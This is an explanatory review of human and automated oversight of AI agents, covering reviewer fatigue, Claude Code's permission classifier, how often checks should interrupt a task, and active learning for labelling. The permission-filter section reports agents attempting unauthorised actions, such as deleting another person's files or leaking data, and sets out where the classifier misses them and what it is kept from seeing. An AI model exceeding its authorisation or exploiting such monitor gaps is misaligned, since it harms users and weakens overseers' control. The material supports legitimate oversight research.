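All of these reviewers were simulated. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Their method still did better than the alternatives, but the answers were simulated and concerned images of colon tissue, not mammograms. That 12-point fall is also much smaller than the declines in the 100-category task, where the method gained most.

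The simulation leaves out much of what researchers know about tired reviewers. In it, every case is equally tiring, short breaks don't reduce fatigue, and wrong answers are spread randomly among the other categories. Someone who has stopped reading approval prompts approves everything, so their errors aren't random. The method also depends on how many cases a person has handled, but that number alone did not predict poor decisions among the Swedish nurses.

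Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, do not assume a particular fatigue curve. Their main system learns from earlier sessions how a reviewer's accuracy changes over time, and also uses whether the reviewer's most recently checked answer was right. It can therefore adapt to someone who improves after lunch. They tested it on simple photographs, using the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled such images. It raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points compared with a rule that ignored time. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but the last was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers per person.

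This is better evidence than a purely simulated reviewer would give, but it comes from three people labelling photographs. In a second test, Mou and colleagues used a simulated radiologist reading chest X-rays. They based it on a real study of fatigue but exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system improved in that test and in another with invented reviewers of hateful posts.

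Without feedback on whether the reviewer had been right, accuracy on the photographs dropped by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned when each person tended to get worse. Feedback helped more when a reviewer departed from their usual pattern. The small drop is encouraging for approval queues, where nobody may find out for weeks whether a decision was right. But the system still needs past sessions with known answers to learn the pattern, and if it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when they have recovered.

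All of these methods give the machine more cases when the reviewer is tired. That makes sense for photographs, which the machine can label reasonably well, but less sense for an agent's most dangerous actions, where the reviewer is there to catch the machine's mistakes. For those, it may be safer to refuse the action or wait for another reviewer.

### How an automatic permission filter decides

Claude Code, a widely used product, handles this problem with an automatic mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this mode is now the default on every plan. It sorts the agent's actions in three steps.

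The filter immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It ignores broader rules, such as one that permits any Python program. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later. It sends everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the folder, to a classifier.

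The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again and reasons before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, it sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of the job the agent is trying to cancel.

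Anthropic reports that on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But on the 52 real cases of overstepping described earlier, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly counted the user as having consented to it. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

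Sending a person every case that the first stage flags and the second releases would create a long queue with very few dangerous actions in it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the published rates, the second stage would release about 810 flagged actions, of which 1 would be dangerous. A reviewer would have to read all 810 to be sure of seeing it, and people tend to stop reading queues like this.

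When Anthropic's filter blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent instead of escalating the case, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Manual prompts return only after repeated blocks, and if no user is present, the program stops. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 safe actions to reach the limit of twenty blocks through false alarms alone, so a session that reaches it probably has a more persistent problem. The limit does not catch dangerous actions that the filter allows.

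The filter's error rates depend heavily on the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed attacks to find the filter's weak points, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and others it had held back. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported far worse results for an earlier version. They used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the request didn't specify exactly what the agent could change. The filter missed 81% of the actions the user had not authorised. Some of these never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of those it judged and wrongly blocked 32% of the authorised actions it judged. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the different workload and see no contradiction.

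A later study helps explain the difference. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same kind of tasks with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three filters approved between 54% and 93% of unauthorised actions. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments, and it tried to delete another person's files too. Under the benchmark's rules, it could delete only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

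More capable classifiers did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and reran the filters on the same actions.

| Test | Unauthorised or dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions that reached the classifier | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests, three products | 54–93% | 10–37% |
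| Yang and colleagues, same actions with the rules stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

Stating the rules reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in the request, none of them attempted an unauthorised action. A user who specifies once which people's files an agent may delete could therefore avoid many separate decisions about deletions.

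However, Yang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's answer key, which made the rules complete and correct, and did not test whether users could write such rules themselves. When Yan asked people to set rules for an agent in advance, they chose "ask" for most rules, which postpones the decision until the prompt appears.

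## When to interrupt a long task for a check

An escalation rule determines which actions a reviewer sees, but on a long task the timing of checks also matters because later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong week, the restaurant and taxi bookings that follow will also be wrong. With ten steps that each go right 95% of the time, about 40% of runs contain an error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A reviewer who checks only at the end may have to discard most of the work, while checking after every step takes ten checks per run to find an average of 0.5 errors.

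### A model of where to put the checks

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use existing agents on five tasks each. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most dealt with errors the same way. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. Then they told the agent what to correct and waited while it redid that step and everything after it.

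The model gives each of these activities a time cost and looks for the schedule with the lowest expected total. Suppose the reviewer has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirmation + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redo + V(m − 1)]

V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish once the reviewer has verified step j. The sum runs over every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could be. Diagnosis covers steps i + 1 to m, and the redo covers steps m to j. Wider gaps between checks mean fewer confirmations but longer diagnosis and redo. Zhou and colleagues find the best schedule with dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and then uses each answer to solve the step before it.

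Their example has five steps, with success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Each confirmation takes one unit of time, as does diagnosing or redoing one step. Correction time doesn't affect the choice of when to check, because someone has to correct every error in any case.

The calculation starts with step 5. The check costs 1 unit. In 15% of cases the step is wrong, which adds 1 unit of diagnosis and 1 of redoing, and then the reviewer must check again. The expected time is (1 + 0.15 × 2) ÷ 0.85, or about 1.5 units. For steps 4 and 5 together, a check after each would take about 3.1 units, while a single check after step 5 takes about 2.4, so the check after step 4 isn't worth having. Working back to the start gives these results:

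| Next step to run | Best place for the next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| Step 2 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| Step 1 | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The reviewer therefore checks after step 2 and, if there are no errors, not again until step 5. The row for step 2 applies only if the first check finds that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong. Checking after every step would take about 9.0 units, and checking only at the end about 9.7. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable, and 51% of runs have gone wrong by the end of step 2.

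The position of the checks seems to matter less than their number. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of three tasks whose steps were all equally reliable, the best policy that placed checks at random points was only slightly slower than their own schedule.

### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled an online shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. The researchers calculated the schedules of checks for agents that get 87.5% to 93% of steps right, so only about a third of runs would be free of errors. Participants did each task once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end, with an error at the same point both times.

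The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them to a single check at the end. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. A late error leaves little to redo, so the earlier checks saved no time.

The average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. On a run without errors, extra checks only add time. Extra checks would help more on runs with several separate errors, which the study left out.

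About 78% of the time went on waiting for the agent, 13% on confirming and 9% on diagnosing, so most of the time saved was waiting time. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would gain less. Eight of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to work this way, and a check would also interrupt their other work. *LHAW* (2026), which studies when agents should ask for clarification, includes among the drawbacks of asking the switch of attention, the delay while the agent waits for an answer, and the loss of trust if it asks too often.

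### When the assumptions fail

In the model, the reviewer always recognises an error at a check. But even in the small study that inspired the model, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. In three of these, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the error began, and they said they had expected the agent to correct itself.

The best gap between checks depends on why reviewers miss errors. Suppose an error wastes all the work the agent does from making it until someone notices. If the reviewer catches every error at the next check, the wasted work averages half the gap between checks. If the reviewer notices an existing error at only half of the checks, at random, the average rises to one and a half gaps. Each error then wastes three times as much work for the same gap, and the best gap shrinks by a factor of √3, for example from ten steps to about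 six. But a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will probably miss it at the next check too, in which case more frequent checks only waste time.

A reviewer can also check the same result more than once. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a formula for the case where an agent redoes any rejected result until it passes t independent checks:

odds that an accepted result is wrong = odds before checking × (share of wrong results accepted ÷ share of right results accepted)ᵗ

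They derived it for automatic checks, but the same arithmetic applies to human checks. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people using the ordinary trace accepted 46% of wrong answers and 92% of right ones, so one check halves the odds that an accepted answer is wrong. If 40% of runs are wrong before any check, 25% of the accepted results will be wrong after one check and 14% after two. The 14% figure is optimistic if the same person does both checks.

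Some mistakes also do harm that redoing a step cannot undo, such as sending a wrong payment. Suppose that step 4 in the example sends money on the basis of step 3. The fastest schedule has no check between them. Adding one lengthens the run by 0.5 units on average and prevents about 0.11 wrong payments per run, so it is worthwhile if a wrong payment does more harm than about 4.5 units of lost time. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Some products already have them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

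Finally, the model does not account for reviewer fatigue. If each check makes later ones less reliable, as in Turan's capacity model, the schedule should have fewer checks and keep them for the points where an error would do the most harm. The model's schedule for each run also ignores the reviewer's other runs. A reviewer who can do 25 careful checks a day and supervises ten runs has only two or three for each, even if the model's schedule has five.

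Corrections can fail too. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that even powerful models struggled when users interrupted them partway through long web tasks. The model for scheduling checks assumes that a redone step can fail again, but no more often than the first time. If corrections tend to confuse the agent, the next check after a correction should come sooner.

### How reliable agents change the spacing

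Zhou and colleagues had in mind the agents of 2025, which often made errors. For a 16-step image-editing task, their model places a check after nearly every step if steps succeed 70% of the time or less, but only one at the end if they succeed 99% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues derived a simple rule for a related case, in which an agent redoes the whole stretch since the last check if it contains an error. When errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is approximately

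√(c ÷ ε)

where c is the cost of a check, measured in steps, and ε is the chance of an error at each step. If a check costs as much as four steps and one step in 100 goes wrong, the agent should stop about every 20 steps. If one in 1,000 goes wrong, it should stop about every 63. Making errors ten times rarer therefore widens the spacing only about 3.2 times.

The researchers tested the exact version of this rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check cost slightly less than a step. They used earlier data to predict that checking every four steps would be the cheapest way to keep failures below 10%. The prediction held on 100 new chains, with one failure. A program did the checking and made no mistakes, so the experiment supports the spacing rule but provides no evidence about human reviewers.

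Reliability also depends on the task. In another test, the same model solved 65 of 70 chains of 16 linked maths problems in a single attempt. If errors were evenly spread, that would mean about 99.5% reliability per problem. A developer therefore needs error rates for the particular kind of work. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for these rates. Many of Zhou's participants thought the shopping task was trivial and wanted fewer checks, although agents often failed at it.

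As agents improve, people also give them longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, though it predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027. If tasks become ten times longer while errors per step become ten times rarer, the spacing between checks grows 3.2 times, so each task needs about 3.2 times as many checks. The reviewer is interrupted less often but has more work to check each time.

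### Approving plans, actions or finished work

Many developers combine several kinds of oversight. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that they set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result.

Approving a plan is the earliest possible check, and early errors cause the most rework. People also seem more willing to object at this stage, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. It is less clear whether their objections improve the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people use an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some neither.

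| What people could do | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Approve or change each action | 53% |
| Both | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results, and both added to people's mental load. People often made good plans worse. Three plans that first scored 5 out of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. Editing did improve a plan that had wrongly combined two currency transactions in one step.

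Having people approve each action clearly helped in one task, a trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to more than 20%. The agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could see this by comparing the two. The study is weak evidence about current agents, because the model is old and most tasks needed only two to four actions. Participants also had to follow strict formatting rules for plans, which may explain some of the damage they did.

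In Yan's more recent simulated day, a model handled some of the reviewing for a third group of participants. It allowed 8 of the 18 actions by itself and referred the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request. This group blocked 53.9% of those 7, compared with 59.6% among participants who reviewed everything. Removing most of the harmless prompts therefore didn't make people better at blocking the actions that exceeded the request, at least in a session too short to tire them. Setting rules in advance also reduced the number of prompts. It saved about 13 seconds in total, after counting the time spent writing the rules, but that difference could have been due to chance.

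Reviewing finished work in batches interrupts people least. Anthropic describes how the self-driving car company Nuro runs research agents overnight so that finished code changes are ready for review by morning. It also reports that people on its business plans who use Claude Code's automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes. This figure measures output, not how many errors reviewers catch.

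Reviewing actions in a batch can reveal problems that a reviewer would miss in single prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, opening a customer list and sending an email can each look harmless but together leak private data. But a batch is harder to read. Dhanorkar found that developers struggle to review code written by agents, and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Relying on tests in this way would have let through every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

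Batch review also comes too late to prevent the agent's actions. This matters little for code that is not yet in use, because the reviewer can reject it without harm. But if the agent has already emailed the customer list, the reviewer can only find out what happened.

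## How active learning chooses which cases to label

An AI agent stops at an approval prompt until somebody answers, so the reviewer has little say in what to look at next. Labelling is less urgent, so a developer with a million unlabelled cases and a budget for a thousand labels can choose any thousand of them. In active learning, the model being trained makes most of this choice. Settles explained in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010) that the hope is to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels.

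### The loop

In the most common version, the developer starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and then works through these steps:

1. Train the model on the labelled cases.
2. Score every case in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be.
3. Ask a reviewer about the case or cases with the best scores.
4. Add the answers to the labelled cases and train the model again.
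5. Repeat until the budget runs out, or until accuracy on a separate set of labelled cases stops improving.

Each question in the third step is called a query. Settles illustrates the loop with 400 points in two overlapping clouds and a model that separates them with a straight line. After training on labels for 30 randomly chosen points, the model classified 70% of the other points correctly. With labels for 30 points close to its current line, it reached 90%. The gap was smaller in a test on real text, sorting newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, where labels for 30 chosen posts gave 81% accuracy and labels for 30 random posts gave 73%.

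Cases can also arrive one at a time, and the system must then decide immediately whether to ask about each one. This resembles an escalation rule, but the purpose is to improve the model rather than to stop a bad case. In a third version, the system makes up its own cases. When Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, many of the images were hybrids that meant nothing to the people labeling them. Human reviewers therefore usually get real cases.

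### Scoring a case by the model's uncertainty

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the case whose label the model is least sure of. There are three usual ways to measure this. If P₁ is the probability the model gives to the likeliest label and P₂ the probability it gives to the next likeliest, they are:

- least confidence: choose the highest value of 1 − P₁
- margin: choose the lowest value of P₁ − P₂
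- entropy: choose the highest value of −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), summed over every possible label y

Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when the model is certain and one bit when it is evenly split between two labels. If there are only two labels, all three measures pick the case with a probability closest to 50%. With three labels, they can each pick a different case, as with these imaginary AI replies:

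| Reply | Allow | Warn | Refuse | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 47% | 5% | 0.52 | **0.01** | 1.24 |
| B | 45% | 40% | 15% | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| C | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.50** |

The margin rule picks reply A, where two labels are almost equally likely. Least confidence picks B, whose most likely label is less probable than any other reply's. Entropy picks C, where all three labels are still plausible. Experiments comparing the three rules have had mixed results. Settles suggests that margin and least confidence suit a developer who wants fewer wrong labels, while entropy suits one who wants accurate probabilities.

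### Disagreement between models

A probability of 50% can mean that the reply is a joke on which people are evenly split, in which case one more label will teach the model little. It can also mean that the model has seen too few similar replies, in which case a label may help a lot. A single model's probabilities don't distinguish these situations.

Query by committee tries to do so by training several models, for instance on different random selections of the labelled cases, and asking about the cases on which they disagree. Two or three models are often enough. One measure of disagreement, vote entropy, applies the entropy formula to the committee's votes:

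vote entropy = −Σ (votes for y ÷ number of models) × log₂ (votes for y ÷ number of models)

This ignores how firmly each model leans. Two models that put the chance of harm at 45% and 55% vote differently, and so do two models that put it at 10% and 90%, but the second pair disagrees far more. Mutual information takes this into account:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

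| Chance of harm according to two models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% and 55% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average prediction is 50% in every row, so uncertainty sampling would treat the three cases as equally useful. Mutual information is highest for the last case, where at least one model must be badly wrong and a label will help to show which.

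*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named this rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applied it to classifying galaxies, explains that the score is high when the possible models make confident but conflicting predictions. The rule is closely related to the older committee methods. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that mutual information equals a standard committee measure, the average divergence between each model's prediction and the consensus.

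The rule has a weakness, which *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) describes. It measures how much a label would reveal about the model's internal parameters, whether or not the model will ever need to make predictions about cases of that kind. The models in a customer-service filter might disagree most about garbled messages that almost no customer sends. One remedy is to favour cases that resemble many others in the pool:

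score = uncertainty or disagreement × (average similarity to the rest of the pool)^β

A larger β gives more weight to typical cases. A more direct method estimates how many errors the model would still make after learning each label. But to do this exactly for 10,000 candidates with two possible labels each, the developer would have to train the model 20,000 times to choose one case to label.

### Filling a batch

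Retraining after every answer is slow, and several reviewers may be working at once, so developers usually send out queries in batches. Choosing the 100 cases with the best scores often works badly. If the model is unsure about one newsletter, it will be unsure about every near-copy of it, so the batch may contain little else. Settles cites an experiment in which batches built this way were often much worse than random ones.

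A diversity rule avoids near-copies by choosing the case that is farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour:

next case = the unlabelled case u with the largest value of min d(u, l), taken over all labelled cases l

Suppose the cases lie along a line, with a labelled case at 0 and unlabelled ones at 4, 5 and 10. The rule first picks 10, the case farthest from the labelled one. It picks 5 next, because that case is five steps from its nearest labelled case and the case at 4 is only four. This procedure quickly approximates a solution to the k-centre problem, the problem of choosing k cases so that no other case is far from all of them. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) describes the core-set method, which chooses cases by solving that problem.

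The choice of distance matters because the ordinary distance between two cases' features gives every feature equal weight, even those that don't help to predict the label (*Diversity-Based Active Learning*, 2026). A pure diversity rule also ignores whether the model is already confident of the label. Developers therefore often combine diversity with uncertainty, for example by grouping the uncertain cases into clusters and asking reviewers to label the central case in each. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) starts from a rule that scores the batch as a whole, so a second copy of a case adds little to the score.

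A varied batch may help the reviewer too. The clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, and a reviewer who has to label 100 versions of one newsletter may lose interest in the same way.

### The best case for savings, and one wrong answer

Active learning saves the most labeling when the cases have a simple order. Suppose a developer ranks 1,000 AI replies from least to most risky. Every reply up to some cut-off is acceptable and every later one is not, but the developer doesn't know where the cut-off is. A reviewer first judges reply 500. If it is acceptable, the developer next asks about reply 750, and if not, about reply 250. Each answer halves the remaining range. There are 1,001 possible cut-offs, and ten answers can distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰), so about ten labels settle all 1,000 replies.

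After labeling ten random replies, the cut-off could typically still be anywhere in a range of about 180 replies. After 100 random labels, the range would be about 20. In general, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε when replies are picked at random, but only to log(1/ε) when active learning chooses them.

These savings depend on correct answers. Suppose the true cut-off is at reply 300 and the reviewer wrongly accepts reply 500. The search moves to replies 501 to 1,000 and never returns to the half that contains the cut-off. The reviewer then correctly rejects nine replies in a row, and the search places the cut-off at 500, so 200 unacceptable replies count as acceptable. The nine rejections should make the developer suspicious, but simple halving has no step for rechecking earlier answers. If the reviewer had labelled 100 random replies instead,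 the same mistake would conflict with the labels on nearby replies.

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time answers all ten questions correctly in 35% of searches (0.9¹⁰). If five such reviewers answer each question and decide by majority, and their mistakes are independent, the figure rises to 92%, but the search takes 50 labels instead of ten.

Any search method needs more answers when reviewers make mistakes. If a random share e of the answers is wrong, each answer carries at most 1 − H(e) bits of information, where H(e) is the entropy of a split between e and 1 − e. Finding one position among 1,001 takes about ten bits, so a reliable search needs on average at least about 19 answers if reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, 53 if they are wrong 25% of the time and 340 if they are wrong 40% of the time.

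Even these figures assume that every reply is equally hard to judge. In practice people probably make more mistakes on replies close to the cut-off, where most of the search's questions fall. If they are wrong about those replies 45% of the time, each answer carries less than 1% of the information in a perfect one. The search then gets close to the cut-off quickly but narrows the remaining range very slowly.

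Uncertainty sampling has a similar problem, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of random cases but 40% of the uncertain ones. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, the extra mistakes multiply the number of labels needed by 16. To break even, uncertainty sampling would have to need only one-sixteenth as many labels as random sampling when reviewers make no mistakes.

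Even when labels contain no errors, active learning may need as many labels as random selection in the worst case, according to a proof Settles cites for models that divide cases with a straight line. Most proofs in favour of active learning assume that the labels contain no errors and that the model can fit them perfectly. Settles also lists reviewer fatigue as an open problem. One method he describes estimates how reliable each reviewer is and sends later questions to the more reliable ones, but it assumes that their reliability doesn't change.

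Fewer labels may not mean less work. In a study of four datasets, Settles and colleagues found that the time people took per case could vary widely, and that active learning methods that ignored this might do no better than random choice. It can also matter who does the labelling. When Jason Baldridge and Alexis Palmer had two people label the parts of words in a little-documented language, the expert worked more efficiently on cases the model was unsure about, while the novice did better with random passages. With only one expert and one novice, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that hard cases need skilled reviewers.

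### Google's advertising labels

In a post called *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google Research (2025) reported a large reduction in the data needed to train models to recognise unsafe advertisements. This training is expensive because the rules keep changing and the models then need new labels.

The blogger joejoe1313 (2025) summarises the method. A language model first labels a large collection of advertisements from written instructions, with few or no examples. Software then groups similar advertisements and looks for places where those labelled safe and unsafe overlap. Experts label cases from these overlaps, and Google trains the model on their answers. The process repeats until agreement between the model and the experts, measured by κ, stops improving.

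In the experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. With the larger model tested, which had 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher in relative terms. A 60% increase, for example, would raise κ from 0.30 to 0.48, which is still far from full agreement.

The reduction in the experiments was between about 220-fold and 400-fold. The 10,000 in the title refers to the largest reduction in Google's production systems. More importantly, the experiments changed both which cases were labelled and who labelled them. A few hundred random cases labelled by experts might also have beaten 100,000 labels from crowd workers if those workers often misunderstood the policy. The study is good evidence that a few hundred careful labels can replace a very large number of poor ones, but weaker evidence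 about how much active learning contributed.

According to thenote.app's summary of Google's post, the experts' labels served to both train and evaluate the models. The agreement figures may therefore measure performance on confusing advertisements, which could differ a lot from performance on ordinary ones.

### Finding relevant documents

Lawyers use active learning to find documents they must hand over to the other side in a lawsuit, and researchers use it to find studies for a systematic review, which gathers all the evidence on a question. For them the model is only a means of finding the relevant documents. They measure success by the share of relevant documents found (recall) and by how much they had to read.

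ASReview, an open-source tool for systematic reviews, puts the documents most likely to be relevant at the top of the queue, rather than the ones it is least sure about. *Screenathon 2.0* describes a cycle in which the program turns each title and abstract into numbers, trains a simple classifier on the decisions made so far and ranks the unread records. People then label the records at the top, and the program retrains and reranks the rest. Several people can work on the same ranking.

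In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2014) used a simulated reviewer to compare ways of choosing training documents on eight legal review tasks. For any given level of recall, active learning required significantly less reading than training on random documents. Choosing the documents most likely to be relevant also generally worked better than choosing those the model was uncertain about, because each relevant document the reviewer reads adds to recall as well as improving the model.

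Ferdinands, Schram and colleagues (2020) found in *Active learning for screening prioritization in systematic reviews* that active learning reduced the number of publications reviewers had to screen by 63.9% to 91.7% when the target was to find 95% of the relevant ones. Teijema, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 29,000 simulations with up to 92 combinations of methods in *Large-scale simulation study of active learning models for systematic reviews*, and active learning outperformed screening in random order in every scenario.

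Random order is a weak baseline. If 1% of 5,000 records are relevant, a person who reads in random order finds about one in every hundred and needs to read about 4,750 to find 95% of them. Any ranking based on even a little information about the subject will do better. The simulated reviewers also repeated the decisions in the published review, so they never tired or made new mistakes. Real reviewers would probably do worse towards the end, because the ranking puts most of the relevant records first and leaves a long stretch with almost none. People miss more targets under those conditions, as the second section described.

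Finding every relevant record can take much more reading than finding 95% of them. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) simulated 35,000 screenings with ASReview on five published reviews and recorded how far down the ranking the last relevant record was.

| Records in the review | Relevant records | Average share read to find them all | Lowest and highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
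| 4,878 | 10 | 2.9% | 0.1–4.4% |
| 8,793 | 104 | 13.0% | 1.8–22.4% |
| 1,970 | 33 | 38.2% | 6.3–53.3% |
| 2,873 | 26 | 43.1% | 4.2–60.1% |
| 975 | 74 | 76.9% | 18.9–94.5% |

On average, between 23% and 97% of the records could have gone unread. The true savings must be smaller, because these percentages apparently leave out the random sample that started each simulation. In the first row, the share of records read never exceeds 4.4%, although six of the seven starting samples contained at least 5% of the records.

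### Deciding when to stop reading

In a real review, the reviewer can't tell which relevant record is the last. Kempny and colleagues tested three rules for deciding when to stop, and none was reliable.

The first method estimates the number of relevant records from a random sample and stops when the reviewer has found that many. It worked in only 2% of simulations. In about 40% the estimate was too high, so the reviewer would have searched for records that didn't exist. In the other 58% it was too low, and one simulation missed 84 relevant records. A small sample can't give a precise enough estimate. If 5 of 100 sampled records are relevant, the true number in a collection of 10,000 could plausibly be from about 160 to 1,100.

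Another rule is to stop screening after a long run of irrelevant records. But the run needed to avoid missing any relevant records averaged 2% of the records in one review and 31% in another, and reached 61% in the most extreme simulation. Kempny and colleagues cite a real review of more than 35,000 records, in which the researchers screened 2,908 and stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row. When they later checked the reference lists of the studies they had included, they found more relevant records among those they hadn't screened. Fatigue makes this rule riskier, because a relevant record that a tired reviewer overlooks counts towards the run.

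The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed percentage of the records. As the table shows, no single percentage would suit all five reviews.

Some researchers therefore combine several checks. The systematic review *Changing organizational culture in community sport* used a procedure called SAFE, which includes switching to a different model partway through screening and checking again afterward. A second model may find relevant records that the first ranked near the bottom.

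Others question whether to aim for a fixed level of recall. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stop when the documents read so far contain enough information for a decision. On reviews of the accuracy of medical tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and the conclusions usually remained consistent with the full evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) compares the expected value of reading more with its cost. This suits a patent search, where one earlier invention may settle the matter. Like the escalation rule, it requires someone to put a figure on the loss from a miss.

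### When random choice does as well

Active learning has a much smaller advantage over random choice when the goal is to train a model than when it is to find rare documents. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), active learning may do no better than random choice, or do worse, when the model has very few labels to start from, when batches are large, or when the data change over time. With few labels, the model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable, so they are a poor guide to which cases to label.

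Published comparisons can also mislead. Reported results for random sampling vary by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings, so a new method can seem better only because it was compared with an unlucky random sample. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* therefore recommends comparing each method with several random samples. Settles acknowledges that researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

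*AgentSSL* (2026) compared ways to choose the best of several trained models using 25 labels or fewer. A few labels were far better than none, but labeling random cases did very well against more elaborate selection methods and had the best average result on one group of tasks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) also raises doubt about whether elaborate methods improve on random selection when choosing which pairs of AI answers people should compare.

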